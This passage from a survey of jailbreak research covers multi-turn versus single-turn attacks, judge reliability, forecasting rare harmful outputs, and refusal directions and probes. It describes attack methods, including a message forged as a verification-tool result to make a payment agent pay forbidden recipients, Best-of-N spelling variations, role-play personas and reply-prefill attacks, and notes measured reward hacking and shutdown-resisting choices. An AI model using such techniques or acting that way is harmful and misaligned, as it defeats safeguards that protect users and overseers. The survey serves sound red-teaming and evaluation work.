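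The conditions apply to MT-JailBench's own numbers too. Its budget and judge experiments used GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two Llama 3 models. Newer models have since replaced all four at the frontier, so the rates in the table are poor forecasts for current products. But the sensitivity to budget and judge comes from how researchers measure success, and there is no reason to expect better models to remove it.

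One prediction from the framework did succeed. Zhang and colleagues swapped components between methods and found that how a method writes its messages affects success more than how it revises failed ones or decides when to retry. They expected that combining the strongest components of Crescendo and XTeaming would produce a better attack than either. With a fixed budget and one judge scoring every run, the combination beat both on 19 of 21 models. Someone who understands why methods differ can therefore forecast which will do better on models outside the original comparison, even without knowing the success rate in advance.

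MT-JailBench can't measure how much the turns themselves contribute, because all five methods use several turns. To measure that, researchers need a single-turn version to compare with.

### Evidence that turns help

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison on a large scale in *MultiBreak*. They trained language models to write multi-turn attacks, tested the attacks on several target models, kept the scripts that worked and trained the attack-writing models further on those. After repeating this several times, they had 10,389 scripts of two to six turns, covering 2,665 harmful goals. For the comparison, a different program wrote single-turn attacks for the same goals.

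The multi-turn scripts succeeded more often, and their advantage grew with the number of turns. Song and colleagues found that in the five categories of harm where single-turn attacks had done worst, using six turns raised success by up to 44.8%. A model that looks safe on some subjects in single-turn tests may therefore be much less safe on them in conversation.

The comparison probably overstates how much the additional turns help. Different programs wrote the two sets of attacks, so part of the difference may come from better writing. The multi-turn scripts had also gone through several rounds of selection for success. The 44.8% comes from categories chosen for their low single-turn scores. Some of those scores were probably low partly by chance, so a second measurement would tend to be higher even if the additional turns had no effect.

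The measured success rate also depends on which model judges the replies. For the multi-turn scripts against DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small open model, it was 83.3% according to Llama Guard and 26.6% according to GPT-4o-mini. Human reviewers checked a sample of the replies and found that Llama Guard had flagged 60% of the harmless ones. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the reviewers on only 13.4% of the sample. A poor judge can still give a valid comparison between formats if it makes the same errors in both, but a judge that reacts to the style of a long conversation would make different errors in each.

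MultiBreak shows that an attacker can mass-produce multi-turn scripts that outperform a good single-turn generator, but it does not show whether the same material would have worked as well in one message.

### One technique behind most of the effect

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) used attacks from a public contest with a $6,500 prize pool, in which people tried to talk an AI payment agent at a simulated bank into breaking its rules. Uchibeke replayed 4,371 of these attacks against 14 models, including recent ones such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. One replay sent the attacker's whole series of messages, and the other sent only the last message. The main results were based on whether money moved, with AI judges used only as a secondary check. At the three levels where the rules allowed some recipients and forbade others, an attack counted as successful if the agent paid a forbidden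 one.

Attacks in one family succeeded in 1 of 2,184 attempts with only the last message, and in 112 of 2,183 with the full series of messages. Attacks in all the other families combined succeeded in 9 of about 37,000 attempts with only the last message, and in 18 of about 35,000 with the full series. Their success rate roughly doubled, but to only about one in two thousand.

Successes rose from 10 in one replay to 130 in the other, and nearly all of the increase came from a single trick, which contestants had used in 103 attacks during eight sessions. They forged a message that looked like the output of the bank's own verification tool, so that the model would believe somebody had already checked the recipient. The trick worked on seven of the 14 models, which suggests a specific weakness in how some models treat claims about earlier checks. A developer who saw only the totals might instead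 conclude that long conversations wear down a model's resistance.

The shorter replay dropped everything the attacker had written before the last message, so it removed content as well as turns, which exaggerates the effect of the sequence. The full replay probably understates what a live attacker could do, because it sent a fixed script. The contestants had written their messages in response to one agent's replies and could not adjust them for the 14 new models. The number of independent discoveries was also small. Of 790 sessions at these levels, only 24 produced any forbidden payment, and one session produced 67 of the 140 payments. A contest with different entrants might have found another successful family of attacks, or none.

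Still, the study shows that one cluster of similar attacks can account for most of an average difference between formats. When it does, the average difference predicts little about other types of attack.

### Putting the conversation into one message

Scale AI's researchers had suggested condensing their multi-turn attacks into a single turn. In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this with the 537 published conversations. They put the attacker's messages from each conversation into a single prompt, without the model's replies, using two list formats and one that resembled computer code. They tested the original conversations and the single-prompt versions on four models.

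In the headline result, single-turn prompts outperform the original conversations by up to 17.5 percentage points. That figure compares the best of the three single-turn formats for each attack with one run of the original conversation. Three attempts have an advantage over one whatever the format, so the search budget problem applies here too.

Comparing one format at a time is fairer. The success rate rose in six of the 12 comparisons and fell in the other six. The code-like format raised the success rate on GPT-4o from 71.5% to 85.8%, while all three formats lowered it on Llama 3 70B, by between 3.9 and 7.8 points. On average across the 12 comparisons, the success rate was about 2 points higher with the rewritten prompts.

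Ha and colleagues also reported how often the judge gave a reply its maximum score, which marks the most harmful replies. The rewritten prompts got such replies less often than the original conversations in 10 of the 12 comparisons. With GPT-4o-mini, 31.7% of the original conversations ended in one, compared with between 15.6% and 22.9% of the rewritten prompts. Condensing an attack seems to preserve its ability to get some harmful answer better than its ability to get a complete one, possibly because a model answering a whole list of questions at once gives less detail on the last one.

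Some tactics also depend on a conversation. An attack that builds on the model's earlier refusal has nothing to build on in a single prompt. Others, such as burying the request among irrelevant instructions, became more effective in a single prompt. Llama Guard 3, a filter model, let through 66.1% of the original conversations but only 57% to 59% of the rewritten prompts in any one format, so a tester who used the rewritten prompts would have overestimated the filter.

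### The same attack in two formats

Even if the average difference is small, single-turn tests may miss some attacks that work over several turns. To check this, Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, compared the same attacks in both formats. They disguised the harmful words in each attack with a simple code, sent it both whole and in pieces over several turns, and labelled the replies by hand. Across eight models, the attacks worked 21.0% of the time in one message and 24.1% of the time over several.

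The average was small, but there were large differences in which attacks worked. Of the attacks that succeeded against Claude 3 Opus in at least one format, 41.7% worked only as a conversation and 8.3% only as a single message. GPT-3.5 showed the opposite pattern. A third of the successful attacks on it worked only as a single message, and none worked only as a conversation. George Ingebretsen, a co-author, concluded on the forum LessWrong that robustness to the single-turn version did not imply robustness to the multi-turn version, or vice versa.

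Chance could explain part of this, because the researchers ran each prompt only once. If every attack had a 25% chance of success in either format, about 6% would succeed in both and 37.5% in exactly one. About 86% of the successful attacks would then appear to depend on the format, even though it made no difference. Disagreement between formats is thus weak evidence that the format matters. The lopsided results are better evidence, since chance should favour neither format. But the study had fewer than 50 attacks per model on average, and only a minority succeeded, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

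GPT-3.5 appeared to resist multi-turn attacks partly because it often failed to understand them. It understood 16.7% of the multi-turn attacks, compared with 25.0% of the single-turn ones, and a model that cannot follow the code cannot give a harmful answer to the question hidden in it. When Gibbs and colleagues counted only the attacks that a model had understood, the average success rate was 28.7% for single-turn attacks and 36.1% for multi-turn ones. This protection may disappear when a developer replaces the model with a more capable one.

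The guardrails they tested were just as sensitive to format. NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's filtering software, stopped every multi-turn attack when it ran on GPT-4, but let through 51.8% of the same attacks when each was sent as a single message. Its perfect score on conversations meant little, because it also flagged 96.1% of harmless conversations that used the same kind of code. When it ran on the weaker GPT-3.5, it did worse with the conversation history than without it, missing 62.2% of the attacks instead of 45.5%.

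In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) turned the finding into a general criterion. Safety generalises between two equally harmful inputs with the same meaning if a safe response to one guarantees a safe response to the other. The two inputs might be a question in English and its Welsh translation, or one message and the same text split over five. They tested models on differences in turns, languages and images, and found that safety often failed to generalise.

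### What a single-turn test does and does not predict

A successful single-turn attack is straightforward evidence that the model has a vulnerability, and anyone who repeats the attack on the same system has some chance of exploiting it. The attack might not work in a conversation, as GPT-3.5 illustrates, but an attacker with a single message that works doesn't need a conversation.

A single-turn success rate is also a reasonable first estimate of how often a large, mixed batch of prewritten attacks would succeed over several turns. In one of the two studies that kept the attacker's text nearly the same, the average success rate was about 3 points higher for conversations, and in the other it was about 2 points higher for single messages. The estimate is much less accurate for any particular attack or model, and both studies used models from 2024 or earlier.

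A low single-turn success rate is much weaker evidence of how a defence will hold up against people who adapt their attacks. In Scale AI's experiment, the six automated attacks combined broke one defence on 10.0% of goals, while human attackers broke it on 75.4%. Single-turn results may also fail to rank defences correctly. In tests by CYGNET's developers, CYGNET withstood every automated attack and another defence, RR, did not, but the human attackers broke CYGNET on 70.4% of goals and RR on 51.7%.

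Matched experiments can't explain gaps of this size, because they fix the attacker's text in advance. In a live conversation, the attacker can read each reply before writing the next message. Results from MT-JailBench suggest this matters. Crescendo and XTeaming, the two methods that write their messages during the conversation, had the highest success rates on all four models when every method had the same budget and judge. The other three methods, including Chain of Attack, plan their messages beforehand. This evidence is only suggestive, because the methods differ in other ways too, and an attacker can also learn from the replies to separate single-turn attempts.

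Running more single-turn tests gives a more precise estimate of the single-turn rate but does not measure how the two formats differ. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) notes that neither Chouldechova and colleagues nor Broomfield and colleagues quantify the resulting gap in the evidence or identify which parts of it more data would close. Measuring the difference requires testing conversations as well, with the same goals, budget and judge in both formats and with attackers who can respond to what the model writes.

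Developers can also try to reduce the effect of an input's format. Broomfield and colleagues built a guardrail that rewrites each input as a plain English request before the model decides whether to answer. If the rewriting preserves the meaning, the model receives the kind of input it has been trained and tested on most, so single-turn results become more informative. The guardrail increased refusals of harmful requests without making the model refuse harmless ones too often, but it depends on a model that can recognise the disguised request.

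Uchibeke checked the action instead of the conversation. A small conventional program compared each payment with a list of permitted recipients before allowing it. Without this check, the models made 140 forbidden payments in 76,842 trials. With it, they made none in 69,297 trials, more than 25,000 of which still included a permitted payment. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the check, but the result is unsurprising because the program never reads the conversation, so a forged receipt cannot affect it. The method works only where a developer can specify in advance which actions to forbid. A developer can do this for payments by listing the permitted recipients, but it is much harder to do for answers to chemistry questions.

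## Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Even a test with the right attackers, budget and judge can miss a failure because it is too small. Test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while popular models answer billions a day. A failure with a one-in-a-million chance per query will probably appear within a million queries, but it has only a 0.1% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000. A developer who wants to know about such failures before release has to forecast them without having seen any.

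### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 0.3% and smaller when *p* is higher, so the upper limit on *p* is about 0.3% at 95% confidence. For *n* tests without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/*n*.

This is a weak guarantee at the scale of real use. A model with a failure rate of 0.3% would fail about 3,000 times in a million queries. To bring the limit down to one in a million, a tester needs about three million clean tests, and a model at that limit would still fail about a thousand times in a billion queries. The calculation also assumes that the judge catches every failure and that the test queries are a random sample of the queries the model will receive in use. Attackers don't choose their queries at random, so a test with no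 failures puts no limit on how often they will succeed.

### Why an average is not enough

Suppose two models, A and B, each fail on 1 query in 10,000 on average. Every query has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making model A fail. Model B always fails on one query in 10,000 and never on the rest.

Suppose model A has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on any query, while model B always fails on 1 in 10,000 queries and never fails on the rest. If many users each send one random query, the two models will fail equally often on average. But an attacker who finds one of B's bad queries can make B fail every time by repeating it, whereas A takes about 10,000 tries per failure. A tester who sends B 100 random queries has a 99% chance of missing all the bad ones and reporting a failure rate of zero.

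Real models can be very uneven in this way. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to make them more effective. Rewording could shift the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, it rose from about one in eight million to 28% in the most harmful version. A forecaster therefore needs to know the highest elicitation probabilities, which a small test probably doesn't include.

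### What refusals can reveal

Sampling many replies to a query shows how likely it is to produce a harmful one, which a single reply can't show. Angell and colleagues sent 313 plain harmful requests to five small open models and sampled 10,000 replies per request from each model. When Llama 3.1 8B always picked its most probable next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 random samples, 74.0% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

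Some of this increase may come from the judge's false alarms, which add up over so many attempts. Even so, the experiment suggests that many refused requests have a small but real chance of success, which a forecaster can measure before any failure occurs.

### Extrapolating from near misses

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a forecasting method based on these near misses. Most of the team worked at Anthropic.

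They begin by measuring the elicitation probability of every query in the test. To avoid sampling thousands of replies, they mostly chose one particular harmful sentence and calculated the probability that the model would produce it, which takes a single pass through the model. They then convert each probability *p* into a score,

ψ = −log(−log *p*)

using natural logarithms. A probability of one in a million has a score of about −2.6, one in 10,000 about −2.2, and one half about 0.4. Scores have no upper limit, so a line that keeps rising never predicts a probability above 100%.

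Let *S*(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. For the ten highest-scoring queries in the test, Jones and colleagues plot log *S* against the score and fit a straight line by least squares:

log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

The slope *a* is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. According to this theory, the maximum of a large sample tends to follow one of three standard distributions under fairly general conditions. One of them, the Gumbel distribution, has an upper tail that is nearly straight on this plot. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect the Gumbel form here but don't prove it.

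The last step extends the line beyond the test. Let *Q*(*n*) be the score that one query in *n* exceeds, so that *S*(*Q*(*n*)) = 1/*n*. Since log(1/*n*) = −log *n*, the equation of the line becomes

−log *n* = *aQ*(*n*) + *b*

and solving for *Q*(*n*) gives

*Q*(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*

Jones and colleagues' formula has log *n* − *b* in the brackets, which doesn't follow from their previous line. The minus sign is probably a misprint, since it would make forecasts badly wrong. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), which later tested the method, gives the formula with a plus sign.

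Every tenfold increase in *n* raises *Q* by the same amount, which means that it multiplies −log *p* by the same fraction. Suppose the worst query among 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst among 1,000 has one of 1 in 10,000. Then −log *p* has fallen by a third, and it should fall by another third with each further tenfold increase:

| Number of queries | −log *p* | Probability for the worst query |
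|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 0.017 |

Someone who assumed that the probability would keep rising a hundredfold with each tenfold increase in queries would forecast 1% at 10,000 queries and certainty at 100,000. The line through the two measured points has *a* ≈ −5.7 and *b* ≈ −19.5. With these values, the formula with the misprinted sign gives a probability of 99% at 1,000 queries, where the measured value is 0.01%.

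Two points are enough for an illustration, but the worst query in a small test depends partly on luck. The real method therefore uses ten points, and even then one unusual query can change the line's slope.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model trained without refusals wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers made each forecast from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared it with the worst query in a separate set of 10,000 to 90,000. They used two Claude models from 2024 and their base models.

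The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query probability 72% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for a baseline that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. If the 72% and the 1.7 cover the same forecasts, those outside a factor of ten must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Developers can therefore expect the method to be roughly right most of the time and occasionally very wrong.

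Underestimates are the more dangerous errors because they make a model look safer than it is. The method underestimated the worst query's risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. Increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 queries also reduced the method's average error by about 0.7, but the baseline's by less than 0.1.

The method did better at forecasting the share of queries whose probability of eliciting the behaviour would exceed a chosen threshold, such as 50%. Its average error was about 0.8, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the baseline. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output when each query gets a single reply, with an average error of 1.3 compared with the baseline's 2.5. This chance could be high even when no individual query was likely to produce a harmful output.

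One fixed sentence is a poor stand-in for a successful jailbreak, because a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 replies per query and counted any reply that contained a key term. Their forecasts for the worst query were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. When the worst query produced a key term in less than 50% of replies in the test but more than 50% in the larger set, they had predicted the change 75% of the time. The task was easier in some ways because the larger sets had at most 10,000 queries and the researchers left out substances for which the model already failed often.

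The method also worked without an attacker. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 sets of standing instructions, like those a company might give a customer service bot, and measured how often each led a model answering multiple-choice questions to pick options such as resisting a shutdown. The forecasts for individual questions were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. But when they combined answers to several questions, the baseline did about as well.

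A more practical test used the forecasts to choose which of two models should write attacks on a fixed budget. Choosing by forecast was right 63% of the time, while always choosing the model that won more often would have been right 54% of the time. The forecasts' accuracy rose to 79% when the choice made a more than 100-fold difference.

None of these forecasts extended more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test, because checking a forecast requires running the larger set of queries. A developer who tests 1,000 queries and expects a billion in use has to forecast across six orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale, but they didn't test it that far, and their forecasts tended to get less accurate the further they extended.

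The method also assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and that attackers do not adapt. New uses and new attacks can break both assumptions after release, and the method can fail even when both hold.

### When the test lacks a kind of query

Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to real messages from chatbot users that had already been marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

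They also worked out mathematically where such errors come from. Luck affects which queries rank highest in the test, and with the usual way of plotting the points, this tends to make forecasts too high. That fits the relatively small share of underestimates in the original experiments. The true tail may also bend away from the straight line, which can make the forecast too high or too low. A dangerous kind of query may be too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear in use, which makes the forecast too low.

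In the original experiments, the same model generated all the queries about a substance from the same instruction. They probably resembled one another much more than real messages do, which may be why the method did better there.

If a small test is missing a rare kind of query, and the common queries contain no information about it, fitting a better curve will not help. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore changed the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a collection of queries into a small set and a large one, used the small set to forecast the worst queries in the large one, and trained the model to reduce the forecasting error.

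They tried this on a game in which a small model has to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were especially strong attacks, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a set of 891 usually contained at least one. The training reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 and made the model far less likely to leak the password. On the toxic messages, a gentler version of the training reduced the squared error by a factor of about 3. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The training also needs scores for a deployment-sized set of queries, so it is mainly useful to a developer who will make many similar forecasts later.

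### Measuring very small probabilities

Forecasts of this kind also depend on accurate elicitation probabilities. Measuring a probability of 1 in 10,000 by plain sampling takes tens of thousands of replies to each query. Angell and colleagues reduced this number with importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating rare events. They altered the model's internal computations so that it refused less often, sampled replies from the altered version, and weighted each reply to correct for the change. If the altered version is 1,000 times more likely than the original to write a particular harmful reply, that reply counts as one thousandth of a failure.

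This technique could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Overall, it needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than plain sampling to get the same results.

Angell and colleagues then used their estimates from 30% of the 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst query in the other 70%, and the prediction was close. This was a much easier test than those of Jones and colleagues. The held-back set was only a little over twice as large as the measured one, and because they split the requests at random, versions of the same request would usually have ended up in both.

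Importance sampling of this kind requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) introduces a method that needs only black-box access. The researchers used it on ten open models and two frontier models to estimate how often prompts from a specified distribution would make a model use extreme amounts of computing resources. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) presents another estimator, which could supply more accurate elicitation probabilities for the method of Jones and colleagues.

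### Trying the same request many times

An attacker who wants one particular answer can also keep varying the same request. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) automated this by randomly changing spelling and capitalisation to produce up to 10,000 variations of each request. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of 159 harmful requests when each was asked once in plain form, and 78% when the variations were tried.

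They found that the success rate after *N* tries roughly followed a power law,

−log(success rate) = *cN*⁻ᵈ

where *c* and *d* are constants that they fitted for each model. If *d* were 0.3, a success rate of 50% after 1,000 tries would become about 71% after 10,000. Using only the first 1,000 variations, the researchers forecast the success rate after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. Their forecasts were consistently too low for the models that turned out to be easiest to break.

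The researchers were much less able to explain which variations worked. When they gave models lists of successful and failed variations and asked for descriptions of each, the descriptions showed no difference between the two groups. They also found no significant relationship between the changes and the content of the request. Successful text variations produced a harmful reply only about 30% of the time when sent again. The difficulty of a request was more predictable, since roughly the same requests were easy or hard for most models to refuse.

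Such erratic attempts can produce a smooth curve because requests differ in difficulty. If each try at a request succeeds with probability θ, the chance that all *N* tries fail is (1 − θ)ᴺ, which shrinks exponentially as *N* grows. Easy requests succeed early and hard ones take many more tries, so the average of this chance over all requests shrinks more slowly. Forecasting the success rate after many tries mainly requires estimating how many requests are very hard.

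Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the success rates is an unreliable way to forecast rare failures. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the rates for different numbers of tries come from the same samples, so they aren't independent. The power law may also appear only after more tries than the test includes. The paper instead estimates the distribution of difficulty directly, using a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. It also recommends devoting more of the samples to the hardest requests.

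*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar approach to forecast jailbreaks. From 100 tries per request, it predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler calculation, which assumed that each request's observed success rate was its true rate, was off by 12.04 points. That calculation assumes that a request that failed 100 times can never succeed. By the 3/*n* rule, its chance of success could still be as high as 3% per try, which would make success almost certain within 1,000 tries.

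Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of tries, as it did in MT-JailBench. Against GPT-4.1 mini, random variations did worse than a trained attack program on the first try but better by the fifteenth.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that no fixed power law holds. In his tests on small open models, the exponent rose from about 0.1 after two tries to more than 2 after a few hundred. He replaced the power law with a model in which each request has its own level of protection and each variation meets a random additional barrier. He used data from the first 100 variations to predict the share of requests that would still not have succeeded after many more variations, up to 10,000. The model's predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.2, while those from Feng and colleagues' method were off by a factor of 1.7 to 2.

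The size of the test set can also distort the curve. Biroli used 400 requests, and once nearly all of them had succeeded, the result depended on the hardest one. The success rate then appeared to follow a new law, but a larger set would have delayed the change.

All these forecasts predict how often a judge will flag a reply, which may be very different from how often a reply is harmful. In a human audit of one of Biroli's models, only 14% of the replies flagged by his main judge were harmful. His method also extrapolated well with a stricter judge, although the failure rates were much lower with that judge.

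### When one try affects the next

The forecasts for repeated tries assume that each try is independent. Kazdan and colleagues state that this assumption excludes adaptive jailbreaks, and Biroli excludes attacks that refine a prompt step by step.

The turns of a conversation are not independent either, because each reply depends on the history. The chance of getting through *T* turns without a failure is

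(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₜ)

where the last factor is for turn *T*, and each *p* is the chance of failure at that turn given everything that has happened so far. A forecaster can't replace this product with (1 − *p*)ᵀ, using the failure rate from fresh chats, because the probabilities may change as the conversation develops.

Suppose that every conversation has ten replies, and that all ten are harmful in one conversation in 100 and none are harmful in the rest. On average, one reply in 100 is harmful. If the replies were independent, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 1,000 would be 99.996%. But 1,000 replies make up only 100 conversations, and the chance that at least one of them has harmful replies is 63%.

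In this example, assuming independence overstates the chance of a failure, but it can also understate that chance. An attacker who knows how to steer a conversation into the bad state could succeed almost every time, even though random testing shows a failure rate of 1%.

A forecaster can avoid part of the problem by treating each conversation as a single try, since conversations with unconnected users may be nearly independent. The probability of failure then depends on both the model and how users respond to it. Angell and colleagues suggest simulating the user, but their experiments cover only single turns. Treating conversations as separate tries also doesn't help with an attacker who learns from one conversation and uses the lesson in the next.

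### Starting from real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) describes a way to test a new model on realistic conversation histories without simulating the user. The researchers took a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with an existing model and cut each one off after a user message. The new model wrote the next reply, and an AI grader checked it for unwanted behaviour. The researchers used the share of bad replies as their forecast of the rate after release.

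They compared such forecasts with the rates seen in actual use for three GPT-5-series models, across 20 categories of misbehaviour. For two of the models they did this retrospectively, but for GPT-5.4 they fixed the predictions before looking at the results. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates.

For types of prohibited content whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, were right 54% of the time. But many rates hardly changed between models, and over all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better on average than assuming the previous model's rates would continue.

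The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking. In reward hacking, a model does something that earned a high score in training but that its developers didn't want. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how tools behaved. Changes in what users asked for mattered less.

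In preliminary experiments, simulating further turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. For ordinary users, generating one new reply to each real conversation history may be enough to estimate a failure rate. This is weaker evidence about attackers, because they choose their next messages based on the new model's replies, trying to make it fail.

The simulation is also designed for failures common enough to count. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour at about 3 in 100,000, the same as the 3/*n* limit from 100,000 conversations with no failures. They still consider conventional stress tests essential for rarer dangers.

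## Why it is often unclear why an attack succeeded

Hughes and colleagues could forecast how often Best-of-N jailbreaking would succeed without knowing why any prompt variation worked, but they would have needed to know why to forecast which variation would work next.

A correct explanation of why a jailbreak worked should let people predict whether an untried attack will work. Similarly, an engineer who finds that a bridge collapsed because it had brittle steel bolts can identify other bridges at risk, including some that have never carried a heavy load. Researchers have proposed many explanations for jailbreaks, but most describe known attacks much better than they predict new ones.

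### Early general explanations

*Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking* (Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues, 2025) summarises two general causes of jailbreaks that Wei and colleagues proposed in 2023, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Competing objectives arise because developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. These aims conflict when a user makes a harmful request and tells the model to begin its reply with an enthusiastic yes. Mismatched generalisation arises because a model learns more in its general training than its safety training covers. For example, it may be able to read Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits, without having learned to refuse harmful requests written that way.

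Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation help a tester decide what kinds of attack to try, but they give little indication of which will succeed. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), role-play and similar templates produced unsafe replies 35.7% of the time, while encoding tricks and direct attempts to override the rules each did so 12.0% to 14.9% of the time. Role-play and direct orders both exploit a model's training to follow instructions, so competing objectives alone can't explain why role-play succeeded more often. The low rate for encodings may mean that developers have extended their safety training to cover them. If so, mismatched generalisation was a good explanation of why encodings worked, but it became less useful for predicting their success once developers acted on it.

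Success rates vary even more between individual attacks. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) reports results for 30 attacks on each of ten models. Success rates against GPT-5.1 ranged from 0% to 94%. AIM, a persona the attacker asks the model to adopt, never worked, even though role-play attacks did well as a category in the MLCommons tests.

### One refusal direction or several

A more specific explanation came from looking inside the model. As a language model processes text, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues compared the average activations for harmful and harmless requests and took the difference as a "refusal direction". *Minionese* (2026) reports that removing this direction from the activations suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and that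 adding it caused refusals of harmless ones.

If a single direction in a model's activations controlled whether it refused a request, jailbreaks would be fairly easy to predict. A tester could run a new attack on the model, measure how far the activations moved along that direction, and forecast the outcome before the model generated any text.

Later work made this unlikely. In 2025, Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. That same year, Zhao and colleagues found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from refusal, so a model can internally represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

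*HARC* (2026) compares how three attacks affect these two signals. A persona called DAN weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact. CodeAttack, which disguises a request as a programming task, suppressed both. PAIR, in which another model writes and refines the prompts, suppressed the harmfulness signal while the refusal signal became active. A tester who measured only the refusal signal would have expected PAIR to fail.

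*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) examines attacks in which the attacker supplies the opening words of the model's reply. The best single direction in the model's activations separated refusals from harmful answers with an AUC of 0.727. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.) Pushing the activations along that direction never restored refusal under a strong attack. A classifier that could combine many directions did better on all four model sizes tested, up to 7 billion parameters, so the activations contained information about refusal that no single direction captured.

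Developers may be able to turn this into a defence. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a way to train a model so that several directions can each produce a refusal on their own. If an attack suppresses one of them, the others still work.

### Predicting success from activations

Instead of starting from a theory of refusal, researchers can let a program search for whatever distinguishes successful attacks. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. The simplest kind computes

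*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where *h* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights and *b* is a constant. The probe learns *w* and *b* from labelled examples, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) used probes to predict, before the model began its reply, whether an attack would succeed. They built a set of 10,800 attempts from 300 harmful requests and 35 attack methods, ran it on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and used an automated judge to label each reply a success or failure. They trained the probes on the activations at the last token of the prompt, with equal numbers of successes and failures, so that guessing would be right half the time.

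When tested only on attack methods included in their training, the probes were right over 80% of the time for three models and at least 70% of the time for the other two. The researchers then left each of the ten most successful methods out of the training in turn and tested the probes on the omitted method. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. Accuracy stayed consistently higher only for Ministral 8B, which had no specific safety training.

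One reason for the drop may be that the probes had learned to recognise the attack methods, which differed widely in how often they worked. On Llama 3.1 8B, the median method succeeded 4% of the time and the best one 40%. A probe could therefore predict success fairly well by identifying the method, without detecting anything about why it worked, but this wouldn't help with a method missing from its training data.

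When Kirch and colleagues shifted the models' activations in the direction that one type of probe associated with jailbreak success, the rate of harmful answers nearly doubled. Shifting them the other way reduced the rate about as much as extra safety training did. The probes had therefore detected something that affects the models' behaviour, but it differed between attack methods. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt, though they acknowledge that there may be a universal feature their probes couldn't detect.

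### What probes learn instead

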